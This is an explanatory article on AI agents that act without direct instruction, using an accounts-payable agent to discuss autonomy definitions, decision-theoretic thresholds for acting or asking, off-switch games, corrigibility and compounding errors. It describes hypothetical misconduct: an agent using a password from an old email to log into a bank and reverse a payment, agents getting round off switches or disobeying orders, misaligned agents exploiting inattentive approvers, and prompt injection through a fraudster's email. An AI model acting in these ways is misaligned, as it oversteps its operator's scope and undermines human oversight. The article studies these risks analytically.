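# AI agents that act without direct instruction: how their autonomy adds to risk and reduces it

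## What it means for an AI agent to act without direct instruction

An AI agent is a system that pairs an AI model with tools, so that it can act towards a goal as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to produce text in reply to a prompt. A chatbot built on such a model answers questions, while an agent can also send emails or change records. A legal briefing on Mondaq also lists submitting forms and starting refunds as typical uses. It distinguishes agents, which have some authority to act, from chatbots, which only provide information.

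People usually give an agent a goal without specifying every action. Direct instructions, meaning a person's explicit requests for particular actions, therefore cover only a small part of what an agent does. Arguments about agents' autonomy are mostly about the actions nobody explicitly requested.

Suppose a company's finance manager asks an AI agent to prepare Friday's supplier payments. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, search past payments, and schedule, hold or release payments from the company's bank account. Partway through, it finds a bill for exactly the amount the company paid the same supplier a week earlier. This may be the same bill sent twice, or a bill for a second delivery at the same price. Nobody has asked the agent to look for duplicates, and the money goes out in the morning.

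### How an agent works

Under the surface an agent runs through a short cycle, many times over.

1. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits, supplies a goal, usually with some rules and a list of available tools.
2. Surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, puts the goal, the rules and the latest observations in front of the model as text. In the accounts office the observations are the new messages in the mailbox.
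3. The model chooses an action by producing its next piece of output. This may be a message to a person, or it may be a tool call, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as a response that triggers a tool to run. Here the call might name the payment-search tool and give it the supplier's name and a range of dates.
4. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
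5. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. Having found last week's payment, it might open both invoices to compare their numbers.

The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call, when it reaches a limit on time or text length, or when somebody stops it. After the first step, the cycle requires a person only where the designer has made it do so, for example by requiring a signature for every payment above a certain sum.

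The model receives everything as text, including the manager's rules and a stranger's email. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants words in material the agent reads so that the agent treats them as instructions.

An agent can choose at every turn not to call a tool. Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a test of tool use that counts this restraint as part of competence. A response is marked correct if the task needed a tool and the agent called the right one with the right details, or if the task needed no tool and the agent called none.

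*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides the goals of agents in general into two kinds. A transient goal is one the agent can reach and set aside, and an invariant goal is one it must always respect, such as keeping a bank balance positive. Preparing Friday's payments is a transient goal. "Never pay the same bill twice" would have been an invariant goal if the manager had thought to write it down. Much of the trouble with unasked-for action arises because people rarely write down the constraints they consider obvious.

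### Three things that "on its own" can mean

In the simplest sense, an agent acts on its own when it chooses the steps towards a goal somebody has assigned. The manager did not tell the agent to search past payments before opening the invoices, so the agent had to choose where to start. Every agent has this kind of autonomy, and there would be little reason to use one without it.

Acting on an inferred need goes further. The manager asked for a list of payments, and the agent infers that she would also want to know about a possible double bill. If it tells her, offers to hold the payment, or holds it without asking, it shows initiative, which means acting or offering to act on a need that nobody has stated. The inference may be wrong, since she may already know about the second delivery.

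An agent can also take an uninstructed action outside its scope. Its scope is the actions, systems and data that the operator means it to use for the task, whether or not anyone has written this down. Suppose the agent finds the password to the bank's own website in an old email, logs in and tries to reverse last week's payment. It is still trying to save the company from paying twice, but in a way that no manager would have thought it necessary to forbid.

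Which of these senses applies depends on how the task is worded. If the manager had asked the agent to "keep our supplier payments accurate", checking for duplicates would count as a step towards the assigned goal, and the agent would not need to infer any unstated needs. But a broad goal also makes it harder to tell what the agent is permitted to do, because it gives some support to almost any means. The agent's technical access does not resolve this uncertainty. Its tools allow it to hold a payment, but the manager may have intended it to do so only for lack of funds.

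### How the definitions differ

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the word entered computer science, and find that it continues among the companies that now sell agents. OpenAI emphasizes the outcome, defining agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes the process, in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use.

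*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has the most recent official US wording. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and two security bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guide covers systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on those surroundings by themselves to pursue a specified goal. It calls them "SI agents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used instead of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. In January, a centre within NIST had used a looser test, which the Mondaq briefing quotes: "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments".

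The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) and identified the features they cite most often. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, summarises the findings. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it for long periods with little supervision. A single program that reads mail and manages payments is an AI agent, while an accounts department in which one agent reads the mail, another reconciles the books and a third directs them both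 would be agentic AI.

Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree and score it on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (the ability to stay consistent in memory and intent over time). They define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance.

These definitions differ on where the agent's goal comes from. In the federal guide the goal is specified, and in the OECD's wording the agent also pursues specific goals, though with room to adapt. Lassiter and Bent include the ability to *form* objectives. In the duplicate payment example, an agent that adopted its own aim of protecting the company from double billing would score higher on their scale for doing so. Under the federal guide, the same behaviour would raise the question of whether the agent had left its task.

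This vagueness affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues, who found that people were unsure when they needed to take over from an agent. Participants also hesitated to issue a prompt at all because they could not tell how far it would go, a hesitation called "prompt gambling".

### Uninstructed actions and control incidents

The federal guide calls an action uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. It defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task's scope or maintain human oversight. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

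Read literally, "uninstructed" covers a great deal. When the manager directed the agent to prepare payments, she did not direct it to open a particular invoice, so even that step is uninstructed. The other parts of the definition do more to determine which actions count as control incidents. If the agent puts the suspect payment on hold and tells her, it has acted uninstructed, but it is hard to call that a control incident unless she or the office's habits had made clear that holds were her decision. Reversing a payment with a password from an old email is much easier to classify as one. NIST, NSA and CISA name unauthorised financial transactions among their examples, and the agent got round a security measure to make one. If the bank had refused the login, the event might have counted as a near-miss, the guide's term for an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried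 a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under the guide, a harmful act caused by prompt injection does not count as a control incident, because the agent was following instructions, even though they came from an attacker. Suppose a fraudster sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to cancel the real bill and pay a different account. The company loses its money just as it would if the agent had made the mistake on its own. Separating the two cases makes sense for diagnosis, since the remedies differ. But a count of control incidents then leaves out a good part of the harm that agents can do, and anyone comparing such counts needs to know which events each one includes.

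The guide also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction. The guide sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, and says that some of it may apply to those who deploy such agents. An ordinary accounts office is only marginally part of that audience, but the guide's terms fit its situation well enough.

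### Five roles for the user

The accounts agent's autonomy depends on what the manager still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses this idea to define five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The paper's example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The levels apply to the suspected duplicate as follows.

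| User's role | What the agent does about the bill | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Compares the two invoices when she asks, or suggests that she check them; carries out nothing until she approves | Plans and runs the whole process herself |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Works through its share of the bills on a joint list and marks this one as doubtful | Edits the list and takes over any bill at any moment |
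| Consultant (level 3) | Leads the work, and asks her whether this supplier ever bills separately for split deliveries | Answers, comments, or pauses the agent, but may have no way to edit its work directly |
| Approver (level 4) | Settles on a hold, drafts the letter to the supplier and asks for a yes or no | Approves or refuses, and lists in advance the actions that need her approval |
| Observer (level 5) | Holds the payment, writes to the supplier and records both in a log | Reads the log, or switches the agent off |

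Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a user who does most of the work by hand, but in the federal guide and most writing on safety, the operator is whoever runs the agent and sets its limits, at any of these levels.

Even an agent at level 1, the lowest level, can show initiative by proposing something nobody asked for, as long as it waits for approval before acting. The manager could therefore have an agent that is alert to unstated needs but has almost no autonomy. This would be useful for a suspected double payment with a whole evening left before the money leaves, but less so if nobody reads the suggestion until the next afternoon.

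The step from consultant to approver matters a good deal because a consultant answers an open question and can supply something the agent lacks, in this case the knowledge that the supplier often splits its deliveries. An approver is given a finished proposal. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve whatever appears, and that a misaligned agent, one with an objective contrary to its user's, could exploit their inattention to gain approval for riskier actions. They also point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential. If it classifies a hold as routine, it will not ask for approval.

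They doubt that fully autonomous agents are worth the risk in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. Their exceptions include work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse, and closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

The scale is of limited use here because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so even their level 5 agent is doing something that somebody asked for. The levels describe how far an agent goes without help, but not whether it stays within its scope. An agent at level 5 could prepare payments for years without exceeding its scope, while one at level 4 could ask a tired manager to approve something it should never have proposed.

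### Why autonomy is separate from capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and hold that it is a decision for the developer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have a lot if the task is simple and nobody watches. In the table above, for example, the manager's agent is no more capable in the last row than in the first.

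They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run unsupervised in the background all day. Removing the accounts agent's payment tools reduces its agency without changing how often it must consult anyone. The manager can therefore control what the agent can access separately from when it must ask.

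Other researchers define autonomy differently. Sifakis ties it to the range of goals an agent can pursue, so a car that handles overtaking and junctions is more autonomous than one that only keeps to its lane. On his view, giving the accounts agent the extra goal of catching duplicates makes it more autonomous, even if it asks the manager about each one. Lassiter and Bent's "capacity" to operate without guidance likewise describes what a system could do, whatever its developer permits. The design view is more useful for deciding how to run an agent, because a developer or manager can readily change the design. Its weakness is that a design describes only what is intended, and an agent can act otherwise, as the one with the bank password did.

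Autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement in stages until it passes. An agent that fails alone and passes with approvals would rank at level 4. But it might have failed alone because its developer built it to stop and ask, or because it could not finish the work, and one would have to read the logs to find out which.

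Capability still affects how much people would want to delegate to an agent. A widely used measure of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and estimates the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report covered METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR had warned since May that measurements above 16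 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run without a person, a misreading that METR corrects on its own page. It also does not transfer easily to office work, because the tasks on that page are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the 228 in its January suite. In a note, METR (2026) puts the horizon 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, which is how an agent would navigate a bank's website.

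Performance on real work gives another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, double the share in March. The tasks and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but completing about half of tasks that take a few hours is far from completing tasks that take a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models also did worse where METR's new tasks called for judgment, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even a small question, such as whether a second bill at the same price is a mistake or reflects another delivery, calls for judgment.

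### Risk against a baseline

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. To find out whether an agent adds to a risk, one also needs a baseline, the harm to expect if the agent were absent and people or simpler software did the work. For any one harm, the agent's contribution is

(likelihood × severity with the agent) − (likelihood × severity at the baseline).

A positive result means the agent raises that risk, and a negative result means it lowers it. Each harm needs its own sum, because the same agent can raise one risk and lower another.

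The baseline for comparison is the accounts office without the agent, which already makes errors. The manager checks for duplicates when she has time, and perhaps a simple program compares invoice numbers and misses any that a supplier has retyped. An agent that reads every bill may well lower the risk of paying twice. If it can hold payments, it also raises the risk that an honest supplier, who would otherwise have been paid on time, goes unpaid for a week. The agent could raise or lower the risk of email fraud, since people fall for forged invoices too, and an agent may catch some forgeries and act on others.

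Whether the agent seems to add risk or reduce it can depend on what it is compared with. It looks like a safeguard next to a careless office, but it may mostly add new ways to fail in one that already has good matching software and a diligent clerk. Adding up the results can also mislead, because the harms fall on different people, as when the company keeps its money while the supplier waits to be paid.

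An agent's speed can increase or limit the harm from errors. The Mondaq briefing warns that an automated system can repeat a mistake before any human process detects it, and at a scale that is difficult to undo. A clerk who misreads one invoice holds up one payment, but an agent that wrongly identifies duplicates could hold up forty before the office opens. The same speed lets it stop a real duplicate at two in the morning, when the clerk is asleep. Decision theory offers a way to calculate whether the agent should hold the payment, ask first or leave it alone, based on how sure it can be and how bad each mistake would be.

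## What decision theory says about acting unasked

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The usual method is to give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it would be, then weight each number by its probability and pick the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this method to software that offers help without being asked. The paper's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule an appointment based on it, and then drafted one, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

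### The thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut's estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Call this probability p. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or does not, and the software either takes it or does not. Each has its own utility, so the expected utility of acting is

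p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action),

and a matching sum covers doing nothing. On a graph against p, the two sums are straight lines. They cross at a threshold, and above it acting is the better choice.

Suppose doing nothing is worth zero, a wanted action gains G, and an unwanted one loses L. If p is the probability that the action is wanted, the expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is above L/(G + L).

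Horvitz adds asking as a third option. Let c be the loss from interrupting the user. If she always answers correctly, the agent acts only when it should, so asking is worth pG − c. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/G. Acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/L, because the expected loss from an unwanted action is then less than c.

In the accounts office, suppose that stopping a real duplicate payment gains 10 units of value and asking the manager a question loses 1. If the agent cancels the payment outright and the bill was genuine, the loss is 90, perhaps because the supplier stops delivering. If the agent only holds the payment and the bill was genuine, the loss is 2, since the manager can release the money with an apology.

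Cancelling beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.9, and it beats asking only when p is above about 0.99. A hold beats doing nothing when p is above about 0.17, and it beats asking when p is above about 0.5. The table gives the expected value of each option at several levels of confidence.

| Probability that the manager wants the payment stopped | Do nothing | Ask | Hold | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
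| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −85 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | −60 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 7.6 | −10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 8.95 | 9.94 | 9.5 |

With these numbers, a hold beats a cancellation at every level of confidence short of certainty, because it brings the same gain with less risk. Horvitz recommends a similar design principle, that when software is unsure it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the likely week and left the rest to the user.

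The thresholds change with circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, the threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action is more of a nuisance, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse. The penalty for interrupting the manager with a question also matters. If it is more than about 1.7, asking about a hold is never the best option, whatever the agent's confidence. Asking about a cancellation can still be the best option until the penalty reaches 9.

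Most managers will not write down utilities, but LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold still implies utilities, whether or not anyone has thought about them. A manager who tells the agent to ask before cancelling unless it is 99% sure is in effect treating a wrong cancellation as a hundred times as bad as having to answer a question. The rule is still taught. In slides for an interaction design course, Mutlu presents it as "Act, Ask, or Wait" and adds checks on timing and on whether the user can stay in control.

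This reasoning depends on p being roughly right. Suppose the agent is 99.5% confident in cases where the manager agrees only nine times in ten. It will cancel, for an average gain of zero, when asking would have gained 8. If the agent could place a hold but not cancel, its overconfidence would do no harm, because a hold is the best option anyway at a true probability of 0.9. Limiting an agent to reversible actions therefore partly protects against poor judgment as well as bad luck.

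### When the answer comes too late

The calculation so far assumes that the manager replies before the money leaves. If the bank releases payments at six in the morning and she reads her messages at nine, asking prevents nothing. It is then worth −1 whatever the probability, which is worse than staying silent. The agent must choose between acting and not acting, and the lower thresholds of 0.17 and 0.9 apply. At p = 0.3, the agent should ask in the afternoon, but at two in the morning it should hold the payment.

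The theoretical case for autonomy as protection is that an agent that must always ask first cannot prevent harm that arrives faster than a person can answer. This case is much stronger for a hold than for a cancellation, which has an expected value of −60 at p = 0.3, regardless of the hour.

The agent often cannot tell whether a reply will come in time. If the chance of a timely reply is r, asking is worth 10pr − 1. At p = 0.4, a hold is worth 2.8 and asking is worth 3 if a timely reply is certain, so asking is slightly better. The hold becomes better once the chance of no timely reply exceeds 5%.

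*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) gives the general form of this calculation. The value of a decision is its expected quality, which depends on who makes it, minus the loss from waiting for it. An agent can compare whole sequences, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide alone", by averaging over possible reply times. Some sequences include a step that changes the deadline but incurs a loss of its own.

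They came to this after failures in an office system their team ran at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software proxy, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered meals. An early version learned from its user's past answers when to hand over a decision. When it did so, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

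The time limit had solved the waiting problem by forcing the agent to decide even when it still knew too little. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with planning over the full sequence of actions, so that Friday could gain time with a short postponement and take into account how much repeated delays would annoy people. They also let users forbid particular actions. The new version made thousands of decisions over several months. They describe these decisions as consistently sensible, but they built the system themselves, and it served a single research group.

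The agent can also gain time by holding a payment overnight and asking in the morning. Suppose an early release cuts the loss from a wrong hold from 2 to 0.5. Holding and asking is then worth 10p − 0.5(1 − p) − 1. This is better than doing nothing when p is above one in seven, and better than holding without asking when p is below one in three. So even a fairly weak suspicion can justify acting first, if the action lets somebody better informed make the decision later.

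### Assistance games and the off switch

A designer can use Horvitz's rule to decide when an agent should consult its user. A further problem is whether an agent that pursues a goal has any reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent with a fixed goal fails if it is switched off, so a capable one may find it useful to get round the off switch even if it has no instinct for survival.

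Their remedy is to leave the agent unsure of its goal. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The agent has to learn it from what the person does. (The technical name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.) The off-switch game is a very small version with one decision. The agent has an action in mind whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It has three options:

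- carry out the action without consulting, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

A person who always chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so an agent that waits gets every good result and none of the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person's decision is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the agent believes U could be either positive or negative.

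Suppose the agent gives its action a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. If it acts without consulting, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If a faultless person decides, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The person prevents an expected harm of 5, so an agent that seeks the best outcome for the person has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

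Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the person's choice is information about U. The comparison also shows that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that is already certain about U, since it has nothing to learn from the person's choice and will gain from overriding anyone it expects to make a mistake.

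They warn against making agents as unsure as possible. An agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants defers when it should act, or cannot pick out a useful action to propose. In their simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from. Their game also has only one round, and the switch is the agent's only source of information. They note that an agent with other sources might do best by disabling the switch, learning what it needs, and only then deciding whether to stop.

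### What changes when the person makes mistakes

Real supervisors are not faultless. If the person in the example errs at rate e, refusing a good action or allowing a bad one equally often, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e.

Acting alone is worth 4, so the agent gains nothing by deferring once the person's error rate, e, reaches about 0.36. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2, which is less than acting alone.

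A person who approves everything never blocks a good action and never stops a bad one, so the value is 4, the same as if the agent had acted alone, minus the value of her time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, deferring helps only if the person's choice depends on how good the action is. Otherwise, she is no different to the agent from a random event. A signature on every payment is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the approver among the five user roles can be present at every decision without improving any of them.

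The value of deferring also depends on which decisions the person gets wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she would wrongly refuse the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −50 action less than 1% of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 6.5, compared with 5.2 for deferring to someone who errs 27% of the time on both. *The Off-Switch Game* bases its results for imperfect people on this formula and on the assumption that the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the agent's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

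Some people should not be given an off switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red button. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version of this point. It compares an agent that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. The two behave identically if the person is perfectly rational, but if she isn't, an agent with a correct model of her does better by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the agent eventually gained more by disobeying when the person was less rational, but it also took longer to learn because her orders were poorer evidence.

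### Confidently wrong about what people want

The theorem assumes that the agent has a correct model of the person, and Milli and colleagues doubt that any agent will have one. They find that an agent whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient than it needs to be but still does better than one that obeys blindly. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the agent is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than a blindly obedient one.

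Suppose the manager tells the accounts agent to pay the second bill anyway. She knows it is a duplicate, but the supplier is short of cash and she has agreed to treat the payment as an advance on next month. If the agent's model covers only money owed, nothing it believes she could want would explain the order, so it will attribute the order to human error and disobey with great confidence. Milli and colleagues call the result "rebellion regret". They suggest giving agents models that are too rich rather than too simple, and checking for trouble early. An agent using one of their estimation methods should obey nearly all first orders, so early disobedience is a sign that its model is missing something.

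The same weakness affects the off switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of human values removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. He concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions than the whole model being right, for instance that one small, verified module works. A limit in the bank's own system would be a safeguard of that kind, because it applies regardless of what the agent infers about the manager.

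*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. People in an office can rarely guarantee either. The second fails, for example, when a manager has just had a phone call that the agent doesn't know about.

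How an agent should respond to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. Earlier work required agents neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of their off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, arguing that an agent may do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. In the accounts office, an agent that finds contradictory instructions in its mailbox and asks the manager to suspend it would be showing useful initiative.

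### How small errors compound

The models above mostly concern one decision at a time, while an agent preparing a night's payments may take a hundred steps. If any failure ruins the task and failures are independent, a 99% success rate per step gives the agent about a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). That chance rises to about 90% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and falls below 1% if each succeeds 95% of the time.

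*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies this reasoning to METR's time horizons. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, the success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the time horizon is its half-life. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. In the example with a 99% chance of success at each step, the chance of completing the whole task falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69.

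The 37% figure rises a good deal if the agent can recover from errors. An agent that notices and repairs nine slips in ten fails fatally on only 0.1% of steps and finishes about 90% of the time. To recover, the agent must notice the slip and be able to undo it, so an agent that works with holds is more likely to recover than one that sends money. A person who checks the work every 25 steps also helps if she catches the errors, because the agent then loses at most 25 steps.

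Correlated errors also change the figure. Suppose all the failures come from misreading the task at the start, so that the agent gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and no step wrong in the rest. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99 runs in 100 now finish cleanly. In the one bad run, the agent gets every payment wrong instead of one. If one mistake makes the next more likely, however, the success rate on later steps falls below 99%, and the agent may finish less often than the simple calculation would give.

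Repeated attempts at the same task appear to be correlated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Running an agent again, or asking a second copy to check the first, may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

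Researchers dispute whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In 2026 Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success rates at different task lengths cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks have a 99.9% success rate per step and the other half 97%, about 48% of attempts survive the first hundred steps, and about 86% of those survive the next hundred. The agent seems to become more reliable, but only because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed.

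Zhao's own estimates use repeated runs of the same tasks. For five frontier models in METR's older data, they suggest that the failure rate does not fall on average and may rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao says the assumptions behind both results cannot be verified from the data. The calculation of 0.99 to the hundredth power is best read as a warning about long tasks, not a forecast.

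### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. They rank systems by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what a program does next. At intermediate levels, models choose tools and decide how long to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance.

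To support the claim, the paper reviews product descriptions, industry surveys and research, and assesses 14 values one by one. It concludes that risk grows with autonomy for nine of them, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and that autonomy both increases and reduces risk for the other five, including efficiency and assistance to users. The paper notes that an agent that can buy things for its user could also drain her bank account.

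Their best argument is about the top of the scale, where an agent writes its own code and can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. Below that level, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block, for example, all contact with outsiders. The manager can put a rough limit on L if the worst the agent can do is hold or cancel payments. If it can run any program it writes, she cannot, and a threshold calculated from a guess at L is of little use.

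The general claim is less secure, because Mitchell and colleagues reason about whether each risk rises or falls but measure none of them, and they mostly do not subtract the harm that people would have done without the agent. They also define full autonomy in two ways. In their table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include a programming agent in a sealed test environment, but the text requires code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude it.

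They close with an incident from 1980 in which computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the false alarm was exposed only because people compared different warning systems. No machine should take a decision like this alone, because the loss from a wrong action is so large that the probability threshold for acting is practically 1, and because there was time to check. With a held payment, the loss from a wrong action is much smaller and there may be no time to check.

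*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers much more capable systems. The paper argues that developers cannot state exactly what behaviour they would find unacceptable, and that a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. It adds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Since the worst outcome is extreme and nobody knows its likelihood, the paper invokes the precautionary principle, under which one should not take such a risk before evaluating it carefully. This differs from Horvitz's method, which requires a probability.

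The "Scientist AI" proposal is to build systems that are not agents. It is based on the view that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals. A Scientist AI would have intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Given the two invoices, the system might report a 93% chance of a duplicate and do nothing further.

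The proposal leaves room for autonomy in two ways. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. They also want to use the system as a guardrail for agents that others build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and, without asking anyone, block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The plan therefore relies on an automatic veto, even though they oppose autonomous agents. In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan, with no results to show how well such a veto would work.

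### The reply from human delay and error

The main reply to both papers is that human control also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues note the view that capable machines could offset human error and irrationality, but argue that people should always keep some control. Decision theory supports that view more than they acknowledge. A supervisor's answer is useless if it comes after the money has been sent, and in the example above, a supervisor who is wrong more than about 36% of the time makes the outcome worse. At the University of Southern California, the software that waited for its users to respond wasted the time of a room full of people.

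These examples support something narrower than full autonomy, though. The accounts agent needs one tool and standing permission to hold a payment, but it does not need to write its own code or choose its own goals. The toddler's car has a single, well-understood job. An operator who knows she will sometimes be asleep can decide in advance which reversible steps the agent may take without her, and keep the irreversible decisions for herself. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept this, since they favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

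The decision is hard when a small step is not enough. Suppose an agent suspects that a thief is emptying a company's account overnight through hundreds of small transfers. Only freezing the account would stop the theft, but that would also block the wages due in the morning. If a correct freeze saves 500 and a mistaken one costs 200, the agent should act when the probability of theft is above about 0.29. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.5 will freeze the account, but if only one in ten such alarms is real, each freeze loses 130 on average.

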